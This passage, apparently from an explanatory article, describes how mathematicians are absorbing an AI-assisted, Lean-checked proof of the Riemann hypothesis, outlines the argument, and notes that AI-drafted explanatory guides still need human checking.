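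None of this satisfies someone who thinks the point of mathematics is understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Someone who accepts Thurston's view can still think that a machine-checked proof no one can survey would let people know the Riemann hypothesis is true, and disagree only about how much that knowledge is worth.

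### Digesting the proof

From the first day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. According to Torres, he also thought it would take years to distil the ideas, and that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean".

In a lecture that summer at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, Tao had already argued that this kind of work deserves more credit. He proposed that mathematicians put less emphasis on being first to prove a theorem and more on "proof digestion", which means explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof, and eventually finding the "right proof rather than its first proof". He considers that last stage the most valuable. When proofs were scarce, journals and prizes could reward whoever found one. Tao expects proofs to become abundant,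 which would make people's time and attention the scarce resource.

AI can help people digest proofs, but Tao calls its record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivialities and rush past the interesting parts. Alpöge had a prose version of the Riemann proof but decided not to publish it. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the text was about 60,000 pages long. Jay had used the larger figure to estimate that Sernau's short version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The same calculation with the smaller figure gives about 310 pages, although compact code probably packs more into each line.

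Even so, people could describe the outline of the argument within days. The clearest summary is in Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It goes roughly like this:

1. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to certain sums over the primes up to *x*. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of height about *x*^0.6.
2. The proof shows that a suitable combination of such sums never rises much above *x*^0.5, at least for *x* between *Y* and *Y*^1.5, where *Y* can be as large as one likes.
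3. When *x* is 10²⁰, *x*^0.6 is a hundred times as large as *x*^0.5, and the ratio keeps growing. A further argument shows that such a wave would have to appear in one of the ranges where the bound holds. So no zero has a real part above 1/2.
4. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1. A zero with a real part below 1/2 would have a partner above it, so there are none of those either.

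Steps 1, 3 and 4 use methods that number theorists know well. The atlas's contributors had a kernel check the deduction separately, with the bound in step 2 as an explicit assumption. Almost all of the difficulty is in proving that bound. The proof uses chains of about √*x* "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of making the chains so long.

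Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, stops at about the same place. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that bound to thirteen further hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which also identifies the steps taken on trust. Sernau's team released a longer edition of its code for readers, about 300,000 lines long, with a guide. Rubinstein has since written a 45-page outline of the shortened proof.

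Others have started to build on the method, although no one has fully explained it yet. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom extended it to a broader version of the hypothesis that covers whole families of number systems, although the result still assumes three published theorems. De Toffoli and Duede say that the ideas in a proof traditionally sustain and extend the discipline because mathematicians can share them. Axiom's result suggests that AI can do some of that work from the code.

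The kernel does not check the explanations. AI systems drafted much of the prose in Rubinstein's guide, which he still labels a working draft, and in Adriazola's account. A sentence in either could misdescribe the formal proof, just as OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations departed from its Lean code. Readers have to check the prose themselves, one step at a time.
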